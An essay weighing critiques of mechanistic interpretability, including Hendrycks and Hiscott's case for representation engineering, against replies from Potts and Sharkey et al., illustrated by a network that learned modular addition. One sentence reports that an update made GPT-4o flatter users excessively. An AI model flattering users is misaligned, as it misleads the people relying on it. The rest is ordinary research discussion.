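Critics of mechanistic interpretability think better controls leave its main problem unsolved. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers have started at the wrong level. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following molecules, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron. Neural networks are also complex systems, with huge numbers of weak connections, so they recommend starting with patterns of activity across many neurons and the associated behavior. They favor representation engineering, in which researchers find such patterns for a property like honesty and then strengthen or weaken them.

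They also note that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If such a short explanation captured what the model does, they reason, the model itself could probably be far simpler. A summary also tends to leave out the unusual cases, where a model is most likely to be dangerous. The autoencoders that found mostly common features illustrate this risk.

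The argument is convincing against the idea that one paragraph could completely explain a model. It is much weaker against an explanation of one behavior, which can ignore most of the model. For example, the law of segregation is far shorter than a description of a pea plant, and it explains the three-to-one ratio even though the plant still needs the parts the law leaves out.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also rely heavily on the field's record. They describe a series of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, including sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind deprioritized in 2025 after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Some defenders concede part of this. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) saw no clear success in safety at that time. When an update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, people noticed the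 problem from its behavior and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, and circuit analysis played no publicly known part. But Potts credits interpretability with improvements in model design, and points out that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, while biologists face a harder task and have not given up.

That comparison is encouraging, but access to a network does not guarantee that anyone can understand it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) offers a better reply, although it appeared before the critics' essay. A researcher who looks for a particular concept in a network can find only concepts that somebody has already thought of. Networks may use other concepts, so researchers also need to take them apart without deciding in advance what they will find.

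One example is a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. The network used a method based on waves, which researchers understood only afterward. Roughly, it treated each number as an angle. On a clock, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. Someone who searched the network for the step "subtract 12" would not have found it, and the network's correct answers alone would not have shown which method it used.

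This example shows that starting from the parts can uncover something that a search for familiar concepts would miss. It doesn't show that the approach will work on large models or that it deserves most of the field's money. Results can settle those questions, and the answers may differ by task. Someone who wants to reduce a known tendency can begin with patterns of activity, while someone looking for an unknown procedure has more reason to examine the parts. Wimsatt advises comparing results from different levels, which favors using both approaches, since each can miss errors that the other would catch.

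The dispute about what can be explained at all is harder to settle. Hendrycks and Hiscott call it an assumption that AI reasoning consists of specific processes that people can grasp, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi present their optimism about this as a conjecture. Neither a failed autoencoder nor successful steering resolves the question, because a better method might succeed where the autoencoder failed, and an engineer can strengthen a pattern without knowing how the network uses it. If the shortest accurate account of some behavior were nearly as long as the network's own calculation, neither approach would let a person fully understand it. Modular addition turned out to have a short account, but nobody yet knows how much of what large language models do also has one.
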